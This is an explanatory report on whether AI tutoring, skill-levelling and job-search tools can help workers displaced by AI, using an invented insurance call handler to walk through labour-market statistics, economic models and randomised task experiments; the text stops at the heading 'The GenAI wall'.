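# Can AI Help the Workers It Displaces? The Evidence on Tutoring, Retraining and Job-Search Tools

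## What displaced workers need and how AI tools might help

A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job because an employer automated, moved or cut the work, not because of personal conduct. Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause such losses, since software now answers customers' questions and processes forms that companies used to pay people to handle. The same software can also tutor people, guide them through unfamiliar tasks and help them apply for jobs. Labour economists are still studying how far those uses can make up for the losses, using theory, experiments and employment records.

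The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people in the United States were displaced, for any reason, from 2023 to 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, reports in its *Challenger Report* (2026) that employers cited AI for 101,743 of the job cuts they announced in the first half of 2026, about 23% of the total.

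Denise is an invented example of such a worker. She is 45, has a high-school diploma but no college degree, and spent eleven years answering calls for an insurance company, most recently for $800 a week. The company then moved most of its calls to an AI system and eliminated her job.

### What Denise needs

Denise's most urgent need is income. Unemployment benefits replace less than half of a person's former wages in 33 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so she may have to live on under $400 a week. How long she can look for work then depends on her savings. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research showing that people with more cash on hand search for longer and suffer less financial distress, but that the extra time does not reliably lead to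 better pay. In one study it cites, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches but brought no economically meaningful rise in later wages. Income support therefore mostly protects the household, and workers need other help to find better pay.

She also needs a new job, and her odds are fair. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost a job they had held for at least three years. Among women aged 25 to 54 in that group, 70.9% were working again in January 2026 and 23.9% were unemployed. They had lost their jobs anywhere from a few weeks to three years earlier.

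Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than before. About 49% of long-tenured workers who had returned to full-time work earned as much as before or more, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* shows that 369,000 of the roughly 1.34 million who reported their old earnings now make at least 20% less, which for Denise would mean $640 a week or less. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced people who moved into more skilled work caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less skilled work never did. A tool that hurried Denise into the first available job might therefore meet her need for income but lower her later pay.

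Denise also needs a say in whether the company automates its calls, how it treats the staff, and what help follows. This need is harder to measure than the others. Notice of a layoff is about the weakest form of a say, and only about 45% of long-tenured displaced workers received it in writing. Those who did were not detectably more likely to find work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes a stronger form, a partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, that links training with workers' input into AI development. But such channels run through employers and unions, and Denise would have needed one before she lost her job.

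AI deployment would serve these interests if people in Denise's position could get the tools, and if using them led to work at close to their old wage before their savings ran out. Counting users or course enrolments would not show whether this happens. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends judging training programmes by job placement, wage progression and retention instead.

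### Why this does not happen by default

Employers buy workplace AI to save money or raise output. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, quotes Andy Challenger attributing November's jump in announced job cuts partly to "companies reorganizing around automation and AI", although employers had announced 41% fewer cuts so far that year than in the same months of 2025. Once Denise has left the company, she is not a customer for these products. She can use a general chatbot on her phone, but developers have much less reason to build her a tool that lists local vacancies and offers a certificate local employers accept, because she is short of money and, with luck, will stop needing it within months. Public job centres could buy tools for her, if they have the budget.

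A company that automates also has little reason to consider how its timing affects other workers' chances of retraining. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) shows this mechanism most clearly, using an economic model in which retraining depends on scarce inputs such as instructors, course places and counselling. The modellers set the system's capacity to match the peak of job losses under slow AI adoption, 2.625% of the workforce a year. In the model, faster adoption creates a queue, and some people who would have retrained give up waiting. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for a long time rises from 8% to 26%. The 8% is a benchmark the modellers chose, and the 26% depends on how they set capacity, so the mechanism is probably more informative than the numbers.

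### Three ways AI could help

An AI tutor could teach Denise bookkeeping or medical billing, setting exercises and correcting her mistakes at any hour, for little money per learner. She would still need a way to pay her rent while she studied. If a shortage of instructors is part of the reason for the queue, a tutor that did some of their work would shorten it.

AI could also do part of a task, so that the job needs fewer skills. Suppose that claims handlers at an insurer have to read medical reports. If software summarises each report and picks out the policy clauses that apply, Denise might handle claims after a few weeks' training, relying on what she already knows about policies and dealing with upset customers. Such technology is called expertise-levelling because it lets less expert people do work that used to need experts. But the insurer decides how to use the software, and may prefer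 to employ fewer handlers. This is one reason some economists call for "pro-worker AI" that makes human labour more valuable.

Or AI could help Denise get a job with the skills she already has. It could point out that eleven years of handling complaints count as experience for a hospital's patient-services desk, then help with the application and rehearse the interview. It might also help her find her way through complicated public programmes, as *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) suggests. That paper examines programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law funding job training, and very few people in its sample received formal retraining. Some of the gain from job-search help may be offset by losses to others, since a better application from Denise can take a job from another displaced worker.

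The help a displaced worker needs most depends on why she cannot find work. In a paper summarised by the newsletter Work Shift, Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, separates four problems that could hold back the hiring of young people: they may lack skills, they and employers with vacancies may fail to find each other, there may be too few jobs, or they may cost more than employers expect them to produce. The same four problems seem to apply to a 45-year-old. Tutoring addresses missing skills and job-search tools address poor matching, while software that does part of the task might make a novice productive enough to justify her wage. None of these tools does much about a shortage of jobs, and Lipson accepts that training alone cannot make up for a fall in hiring caused by AI.

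### What keeps people without credentials out

A credential is a degree, certificate or licence that shows skill to employers or gives legal permission to do a task. A credential barrier is whatever keeps a person without the credential out of a job. The barrier can be a lack of skill, a lack of proof of skill, or a legal rule, and AI affects each differently.

AI can help most when a worker lacks a skill. If Denise cannot keep accounts, an AI tutor can teach her, or accounting software can do enough of the work that she no longer needs to know how. A job-search tool will not teach her bookkeeping, but it can direct her to jobs that do not require it.

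Suppose Denise has learned bookkeeping from a chatbot. An employer reading her CV still sees a high-school diploma and eleven years of phone work. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), a study of freelance knowledge workers, uses the term "invisible competencies" for skills learned with AI, which lack the social traces that make skills learned from peers visible to clients. The parallel is loose, because freelancers are not displaced workers and they sell their work project by project. Still, a recruiter who filters applications by degree seems no more likely than those clients to notice what Denise has taught herself. Tutoring alone could leave her with a skill she can't prove. A test that employers trust would help, and so might a job-search tool that helped her assemble samples of her work.

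Legal rules are the barrier AI can do least about. To become a licensed practical nurse, Denise would have to complete an approved training programme and pass a licensing exam. An AI tutor can prepare her for the exam, but it cannot replace the programme. Even if software made her competent at a nurse's tasks, she could not lawfully do them without a licence. Only legislators and licensing boards can change those rules. A job-search tool can still show her the quickest approved path, or related jobs that need no licence.

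### Substitute for credentials, or amplifier of skill?

Optimists about AI tend to see it as a substitute for costly credentials. A degree takes years and a lot of money, and most graduates use only part of what it covers. If AI can supply the relevant knowledge when a task requires it, someone with good sense and experience with customers might manage without the degree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an estimate by Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín that the college wage premium has fallen since 2022 from 0.626 to 0.575 log points, or from about 87% extra pay to about 78%. They trace roughly 28% of the fall to AI-exposed occupations, where technology has taken over tasks. This is limited support for the optimists' view, because the gap can narrow when graduates earn less, without anyone like Denise earning more. Some of those graduates may then apply for the jobs she wants.

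The other view is that AI amplifies the skills people already have, because checking its output takes knowledge. The freelancers in *Upskilling with Generative AI* found verification a burden even though they were already selling skilled work. Denise may not notice when the software puts an expense in the wrong account, as a trained bookkeeper would. *Beyond Automation* (2025) goes furthest, warning that AI could leave a small, highly skilled minority better off while most workers face pressure from displacement. That is a forecast, but it fits payroll research, cited in *The Capability Transfer*, in which young workers have lost ground in occupations built on textbook knowledge while experienced workers have gained where skill comes from practice.

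I think these findings don't flatly contradict each other, because they are partly about different people. Incumbents already work in an occupation, while entrants are people who can join it only because of a new tool. A tool can help the weakest incumbents on a team while the company still hires only graduates, or hires nobody. That may partly explain why experiments often find that AI helps less skilled workers most, while data on actual use and employment often show larger benefits for people who are already skilled. Denise will be an entrant in almost any job she takes next, so what matters most for her is whether AI takes over the part of the work that kept her out. She is no closer to the job if the remaining work requires judgement that people acquire over years in the trade, but she may be ahead of many graduates if it is mostly dealing with people.

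### Terms for reading the evidence

People who sign up for a training course differ from people who don't. They may be keener or have more savings, and might have found work anyway. Random assignment addresses this by using a lottery to decide who gets an offer. If 660 of 1,000 lottery winners have jobs a year later, compared with 600 of 1,000 losers, the offer raised employment by about 6 percentage points, give or take some chance variation.

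That figure is the effect of the offer, which is the average effect on everyone offered the course, whether or not they took it. The effect of use is the estimated effect on those who attended because of the offer. If 500 of the 1,000 winners attended and none of the losers did, the effect of use is 6 divided by 0.5, or 12 points, assuming the offer has no effect on people who don't attend. A government deciding whether to fund the course should care mainly about the 6-point effect, while Denise should consider the 12-point effect when deciding whether to attend.

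Studies of learning usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a gain of 0.2 SD is 20 points, enough to move an average student past about 8 in every 100 test-takers.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. For example, if AI could do or speed up 14 of a job's 20 equally weighted tasks, the job's exposure is 70%. Some measures count only the tasks people already use AI for. On one of these, from the AI company Anthropic, customer service representatives score 70.1% (Euronews, 2026). Neither kind of measure predicts job losses. Manning and Aguirre say exposure is at best often necessary for displacement by AI, and not sufficient.

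*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure to AI is a poor guide to who would suffer most. The researchers scored 356 occupations on workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job density, and the more exposed occupations tended to score better. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, about 86% of them women, combined high exposure with very little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. These are averages for occupations, so they can miss a software developer with no savings. They also rest mainly on evidence from past job losses that were fairly local. If AI hit many related occupations at once, the availability of other jobs could matter more than a worker's savings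 or skills.

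## Economic theory: when AI helps workers without credentials

A job's exposure to AI doesn't show what the remaining work will pay or who will be able to get it. Economists usually approach those questions by asking how scarce the necessary expertise is.

School crossing guards in the United States typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, though both prevent traffic collisions. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use this comparison to explain that expertise is valuable when it is both needed and scarce. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Many credentials certify scarce expertise, so a technology that changes who can do a task also changes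 what the credential is worth.

### Five kinds of technology

The three economists sort new technologies into five kinds, and illustrate the first four with electrical cabling.

1. Labour-augmenting technology makes workers faster at what they already do. An electrician who swaps a hand-operated cable stripper for an electric one is an example.
2. Capital-augmenting technology improves a machine that workers already use, such as a lighter and faster version of the electric stripper.
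3. Automation moves a task from people to machines, as a robot that installed the cable by itself would do.
4. New-task-creating technology produces work that nobody did before. Ethernet, fibre optics and occupancy sensors made the wiring of buildings far more complex, and somebody had to learn to plan, install and maintain it.
5. Expertise-levelling technology can be as simple as a pulse oximeter. It lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen, which used to take one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

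They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and only technology that creates new tasks meets that definition without conditions. Tools of the first two kinds raise output per hour, but if the price of cabling falls faster than output rises, installers earn less. Automation makes the installers' know-how obsolete. Levelling helps the technician with the oximeter but may reduce the value of what the laboratory staff know. A new task has no existing workforce to undercut, and it creates demand for expertise that is still rare.

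Most real tools mix these kinds. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI products for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer have reason to pay for training. The second suggests tests and procedures to qualified mechanics, which helps all of them tackle harder faults but also lets juniors compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no incumbents. It is the only one they call unequivocally pro-worker.

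This ranking suits workers in general better than it suits displaced workers. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, so new work matters a great deal over decades. But after 1980 automation fell mainly on production, clerical and administrative jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require far more formal education. Most of it was not a realistic option for people without degrees. Denise, the former insurance call handler, might therefore gain more from a levelling tool with ambiguous effects than from a technology that creates jobs for engineers.

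### Which tasks the machine takes

A technology can affect two equally exposed jobs very differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by assuming that people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks machines have not taken over. A worker can therefore enter an occupation only if they can do its hardest remaining task.

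Suppose an insurer's claims handlers talk to customers, read medical reports and judge suspected fraud, in rising order of difficulty. If AI reads the reports but handlers still judge fraud, a worker who can't judge fraud remains shut out, however good the software is. If AI also judges fraud, that worker can do the job, but so can many other people, which pushes the wage down. If AI takes over only the conversations, the job becomes more specialised, with higher pay and fewer people able to do it. The more doubtful assumption is that one handler must do all the remaining tasks, since an insurer could split the job and send suspicious claims to a specialist.

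The historical evidence comes from computerisation. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping tasks and left them with problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their most expert work and kept the counting, weighing and stocking. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern of pay and employment moving in opposite directions in data on 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work.

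This history is discouraging for Denise, who was thinking of learning bookkeeping, because software made that occupation better paid and harder to join. AI might reverse this trend if it takes over the problem-solving too. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to raise the barriers around some elite occupations while opening up others.

Who benefits may also depend on whether the AI works alone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) summarises models by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that needs a human operator helps the least knowledgeable most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. An insurer could buy either kind. Software that drafts a claims decision for Denise to check needs an operator, while an agent that settles ordinary claims and passes unusual ones to a senior handler is autonomous.

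### A worked example

Suppose 100 people do a job that pays $40 an hour, and employers' demand for them follows the formula L = A × w^(−1.5), where L is the number of workers employers want, w is the hourly wage and A is the size of the demand. The exponent means that employers hire about 1.5% more people when the wage falls by 1%. Employers want 100 workers at $40 when A is about 25,300.

Now a tool qualifies another 100 people, who earned $20 an hour elsewhere. For all 200 to work in the occupation, the wage must fall until employers want to hire all of them. Solving 200 = 25,300 × w^(−1.5) gives a wage of about $25.20. Cheaper or better service may also attract more customers, which raises A.

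| Demand (A) | Wage | Each entrant | Each incumbent | All 200 workers, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $25.20 | gains $5.20 | loses $14.80 | lose $960 |
| Up 30% | about $30 | gains $10 | loses $10 | break even |
| Doubled | $40 | gains $20 | no change | gain $2,000 |

With unchanged demand, workers as a group lose even though the tool makes the economy richer. Employers and their customers gain about $2,080 an hour from cheaper labour, more than twice the workers' combined loss. Workers do worse if hiring responds less to wages. With an exponent of −0.5, the wage would fall to $20 and only about 41 of the 100 newcomers would find places. Those newcomers would gain nothing by moving, and incumbents would lose half their pay.

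Ride-hailing apps offer a parallel. They removed the need to know a city's streets or own a taxi medallion. Acemoglu and colleagues think this likely explains why employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, and why their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Entrants now far outnumber the drivers whose knowledge lost its value.

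Displaced workers can gain or lose from such a tool. Denise used to earn $800 for a 40-hour week, or $20 an hour, so she resembles the entrants. At $25.20 she would earn about a quarter more than before, and her gain would be larger still if the alternative were no job. But the same tool would badly hurt a 50-year-old claims handler with a mortgage based on $40 an hour. If a union contract kept the wage at $40 and demand did not grow, employers would still want only 100 people, now chosen from 200, and every entrant they hired would displace an incumbent. Denise could also become one of those incumbents if she spent two years qualifying for an occupation just before a tool opened it to everyone.

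### Two models of the whole economy

The example holds the rest of the economy fixed. General-equilibrium models let workers move between all occupations while prices and wages adjust. Two recent ones predict gains for workers with less education, but for different reasons.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model AI as speeding up tasks, automating them, or simplifying them by reducing the skill they require. They estimate the model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey and the skill requirements of 19,530 tasks. Simplification favours less skilled workers because the productivity penalty grows with the square of the gap between a worker's skill and the task's requirement. A worker one point short in one skill, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at the task, and the penalty is about 16% at two points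 and 33% at three. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, a worker who was three points short becomes about 25% more productive, and a worker who was one point short gains about 4.5%.

In the paper's moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45% rise in lifetime wages, and the lowest-skilled gain most. *Study*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), presents 15 to 45% as the minimum gain for lower-skilled workers, which is stronger than the paper's wording.

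These figures depend on several assumptions, including a forecast of which tasks AI will simplify. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models, including GPT-4o, to rate how much AI would lower each task's requirements, and the most common rating in the moderate scenario was a one-point reduction. Since 2022, employers have asked for less specialised expertise in job advertisements for the occupations rated as most simplified, which gives the ratings some outside support.

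The model also has no unemployment. Changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, but she always has a job, so the model omits the months in which Denise lives on her savings. It also omits income from capital, which matters if AI raises profits more than wages. Older workers' gains vary most, because some have spent decades on skills that lose their value. In the model, total wages in office and administrative support fall, and AI can automate all 12 of the tasks that make up telemarketing.

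The cost of adopting AI changes the results most. The main version of Althoff and Reichardt's model assumes that everyone adopts AI. They then add an adoption cost, estimated from 2024 surveys of who uses AI at work, which takes 28% of output for the slowest learners and 22% for the fastest. With this cost, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, although the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%. Since average pay barely rises, the narrowing must partly come from lower pay for some people. Althoff and Reichardt expect adoption costs to fall as the technology matures, so they regard this version as conservative. It may still be more useful for policy, because if adoption is costly, helping workers learn to use AI could matter as much as the AI itself.

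Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, leave out simplification and focus on three elasticities: how easily machines replace workers within an occupation (σ), how strongly customers respond when the occupation's output gets cheaper (ψ), and how easily workers move to other occupations (κ). In the simplest version of the model, a fall in an occupation's costs changes its relative wage in proportion to (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1).

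With made-up values of 2 for σ, 1 for ψ and 2 for κ, the fraction is one third, so AI that lowers the occupation's relative costs by 10% lowers its relative pay by about 3.3%. If workers can leave easily, with κ at 8, pay falls by only about 1.1%, because those who move spread the pressure over other occupations. If customers respond strongly, with ψ at 3 and κ back at 2, pay rises by about 3.3% instead. The outcome in the claims-handling example also depended on whether competition for the work or demand for it increased more.

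In their model, language models raise real income by 8.7%, with about 20% of the gain coming from longer hours and 30% from higher employment. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a plain-language summary from the institute that published the paper, reports a gain of around 9.3% for high-school dropouts. That is barely above the average, and most of the variation in gains is within income groups. Dropouts gain mainly because AI makes the whole economy more productive while many of them do manual work that language models hardly affect. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, by contrast, they gain by moving into better occupations.

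Two assumptions matter most here. The first is that productivity gains measured in an experiment with management consultants can be applied to other occupations, scaled by each occupation's exposure. Nobody knows how well consultants' results carry over to payroll clerks. The second is about how easily workers can move. RFBerlin notes that the effects become more unequal if moving is harder than the model assumes. Carpena and Galle estimate that mobility tends to fall with age, so a 45-year-old is likely to find moving harder than a younger worker.

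In both models, administrative workers fare badly compared with others, which bears directly on Denise. In Carpena and Galle's model, real wages rise in every occupation, but they rise least for administrative services and scientific technicians. The people most likely to lose office jobs to AI would need to leave office work to share fully in the gains.

### Gains that go to firms and owners

An AI tool can make workers more equal at a task while shifting income to whoever owns the tool. Chen and Meng (2026) model this possibility in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, assuming that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If a novice handles 10 cases a day and an expert 20, and AI adds 6 to each, the expert goes from handling twice as many cases as the novice to about 1.6 times as many. Several experiments show this pattern on tasks that AI does well. Greater skill then brings less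 extra pay, and value shifts to things that AI cannot reproduce, such as proprietary data, computing power and distribution networks. Ownership of these is far more concentrated than skill is.

Whether AI's equalising or concentrating effect is larger depends on two conditions. The first is AI's price and availability. If AI is proprietary and expensive, firms with large assets gain an advantage, but if it becomes a cheap commodity, for instance through open-source models, the concentrating effect reverses. The second is how much of their profits firms share with their staff. When rich firms share profits, pay differs more between firms, so in the model more sharing can increase wage inequality. The outcome changes from equalising to concentrating when about 17% of a change in profits reaches pay, and estimates of the true share range from 7 to 25%.

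At the values Chen and Meng consider most plausible, inequality rises by 0.005 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. That estimate deserves little weight because it was one of the targets they fitted the model to, and when they drop it the model predicts a fall of 0.009. They say they have identified a mechanism, not a verdict. Their measure also seems to follow wages, so if owners kept all the gains, it would show inequality falling. Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that their own model, which leaves out capital income, could miss gains that go to owners, and Chen and Meng's argument is most useful for addressing that gap. Both models could be right, since Denise's pay might rise towards an expert's while the share of income that goes to pay shrinks.

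Chen and Meng also predict that AI may make credentials matter more, contrary to the hope that it could substitute for them. If AI makes everyone's work samples look good, employers learn less from a sample and may rely more on the degree. They call this untested, and it is the weakest step in their argument. But it would make it even harder for Denise to prove a skill that she has.

### Why the market may undersupply pro-worker AI

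Acemoglu and colleagues think that firms build and buy too few tools of the kind they favour, though they admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that the evidence is anecdotal. They consider whether such tools are harder to build or less profitable than automation, but doubt that this fully explains the shortage.

Their best-developed reason concerns employees who earn more than they could elsewhere, a surplus economists call a rent. For example, a team might produce $1,000,000 of value a year and earn $600,000, of which $150,000 is rent. A tool that makes team members easier to replace lets the firm cut their pay to $450,000. Even if the tool also lowers output to $950,000, profit rises from $400,000 to $500,000, so the firm buys it. The three economists cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents, which hurts workers' pay. A firm in conflict with a union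 has a similar motive, because automation reduces its dependence on union members.

Developers sell automation if their customers want to cut costs, and companies that have built their business on it are slow to change. Start-ups that build on those companies' platforms face the same pressure. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn something new. Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues blame an ideology in the AI field whose highest goal is machines that can outdo people at everything, though this claim is the hardest to test. They also believe AI suits collaboration better than automation, partly because it is too unreliable to work alone, but that reason weakens as AI agents complete longer tasks unaided.

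### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans's main objection to the proposal is that its definition of "pro-worker" contains a paradox. A pro-worker technology is supposed to spread capabilities and also make them more valuable. But expertise earns a high wage because it is scarce, and spreading a capability normally makes it less scarce.

Gans illustrates the point with education, another levelling technology. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Hardly anyone concludes that schooling was bad for workers. Gans adds that nobody can reliably predict which kind a tool will be. Acemoglu and colleagues present an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker because it might let teachers work in more sophisticated ways, but it might equally enable more people to teach. He also sees no clear connection between the market failures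 they allege and the nine policy directions they propose, which range from tax reform to looser licensing.

This objection can be partly answered, because scarcity depends on demand as well as on the number of qualified people. In the worked example, the tool doubled the number who could do the job, and the wage stayed at $40 because demand doubled too. If demand had more than doubled, pay would have risen along with capability. New work is a measurable case in which demand arrives along with the skill. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, and that such work pays more because it requires novel, scarce expertise. The definition is therefore coherent, but it describes a market outcome rather than a property of the software. Economists can often apply it only afterwards, so much of Gans's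 point about prediction stands.

One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples supports him. They describe an AI assistant that guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results, and compare it with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two technologies are similar. One employer uses its software to build workers' independence and the other to control them, so a subsidy for pro-worker software could easily pay for both.

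Acemoglu and colleagues call levelling ambiguous, not harmful, so the comparison with schooling is less damaging than it looks. But schooling has an advantage for a displaced worker, because the skills are portable. Denise could take what she learned in school to her next employer, but if she can handle claims only with her employer's software, she loses that skill when she leaves or when the insurer buys something better. A tool that teaches while it helps would be closer to schooling.

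Gans is right that the policies do not follow from the diagnosis of market failure. The rent argument does identify a specific distortion, since firms can profit from tools that lower total output. But it concerns employees with pay worth protecting, and is little help in predicting whether anyone will build tools for people who have already lost their jobs.

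## Task experiments: can AI stand in for a degree?

Economic models of levelling need a figure for how far AI lowers the skill a task requires, and Althoff and Reichardt got theirs by asking language models. Researchers can measure something close to it by giving everyone the same task, letting a randomly chosen group use AI, and comparing the results. Early experiments on professional writing and management consulting found that weaker performers gained most, but the participants were college-educated professionals and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Those results couldn't show whether AI would let someone like Denise do work employers usually give to graduates.

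### A business problem, with and without AI

In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies for an experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a university or technical degree. The other 654 had completed more than half, and most of them had graduated.

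Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances shop. An attached report, with text, a figure and a table, contained all the information they needed. Participants had to write a reply that answered three questions about the problem and proposed a solution. For a good reply, they could earn up to about $18 in gift cards, roughly 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage. About half the participants also got a short tutorial and a chat window with an assistant that already had the report and was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model.

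Another OpenAI model graded the replies, with two-thirds of the score for content and one-third for writing. Two students who marked a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had been offered AI, gave very similar scores.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher, enough to move an average member of the less educated group from the 50th to about the 71st percentile of that group. With AI, the less educated group improved by 1.242 SD and the more educated group by 0.834 SD. This closed about three-quarters of the gap, leaving 0.139 SD, with a margin of error from zero to about 0.3 SD. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. With AI, 84% of the less educated group found the root cause of the problem, up from 50% without it, compared with 65% of the more educated group working unaided.

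These are the effects of being offered the chat window, whether or not people used it. Among the less educated, 81% of those offered it used it, and the researchers estimate that 11% of those without it broke the rules by using another AI. Dividing the 1.242 SD effect of the offer by that 70-point difference gives an effect of nearly 1.8 SD for using AI.

The chat logs help explain why a gap remained. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. The more educated gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem and were more likely to work through it in planned steps (22% against 14%). The less educated were more likely to submit the assistant's text unchanged (70% against 60%). This doesn't seem to have lowered their scores much, since people who pasted everything scored about as well as people who mixed in their own writing.

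The task suited AI well because it required no knowledge of a particular firm or industry, and the researchers had set the difficulty so that less educated people would struggle without help. They mention a British experiment in which education made no difference to unaided performance, so there was no gap for AI to close. The three-quarters figure therefore applies to one kind of office problem and doesn't measure how much of a degree's value AI can replace.

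### Once the assistant was gone

Denise would also want to know whether she'd be any better at the work once the software was gone. Immediately after the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause to the boss in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about the case.

Less educated people who had been offered AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not. The gain for more educated people was smaller and could be due to chance. All of the improvement came from the question about the root cause, which the assistant had often already explained. The more educated still scored 0.2 SD higher than the less educated.

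The researchers then divided the people who had been offered AI by how long they spent on the task and how much of it they asked the assistant to help with. Scores are in standard deviations, with zero as the average for less educated people without AI.

| Time spent | Help requested | Task score | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Less | More | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| More | Less | 0.93 | 0.49 |
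| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help from the AI assistant wrote equally good replies whether or not they took their time. But once the assistant was gone, those who had rushed could explain little more than the average less educated person who never had it. Those who had taken their time did well, and the ones who had also used AI heavily did best.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose how long to spend. The slower ones may have been more conscientious or more interested in the problem, which would have helped them on any follow-up. The pattern holds after adjusting for education, age, gender and work experience, but none of those captures conscientiousness. Time is also a crude measure of engagement.

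Cruces and colleagues call the effect carry-over rather than learning, because participants did not have to solve a new problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a more worrying effect in trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with AI, people performed worse on their own and gave up more often. The two results may be compatible, because recalling a diagnosis that an assistant has just supplied is easier than working out a new answer, and people used to instant answers may lose patience with the harder task.

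### Studying a technical subject with ChatGPT

Some people use AI to learn, not only to finish work. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work. The students had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, friends or anything else except language models.

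The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group. Only those who stayed took the exam, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The difference remained after Anand and Idan adjusted for grades and scores on an initial test, but those adjustments can't fully correct for differences in who left.

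Gains from ChatGPT depended on what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the skill of asking a model precise questions, checking its answers and refining the exchange. Novices with this skill gained the most, and much more than novices without it. Neither grades nor initial test scores predicted who gained most.

This would be good news for people without degrees, since the skill looks teachable and need not come from a university. But everyone in the sample was already at university, so the study can't show whether the skill is as common among people who never went. In Cruces and colleagues' logs, more educated participants instructed the assistant better, so it may not be. Anand and Idan are also inconsistent about how they measured the skill, listing it among the things students rated in themselves but later writing that they inferred it from behaviour. They detected no effect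 of prior knowledge, but the sample was too small to rule one out. In an exploratory analysis, students who knew least at the start got no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask.

Anand and Idan also tried several ways of helping the novices who had ChatGPT. Some received a concept map, which listed the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them. They averaged 45%, against 38% for novices with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were much less spread out (an SD of 14 points, against 22). The map seemed to help novices with low interaction skill the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference (37%). The evidence for the map is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a map costs almost nothing to provide, so a retraining programme would lose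 little by trying one.

### The GenAI wall

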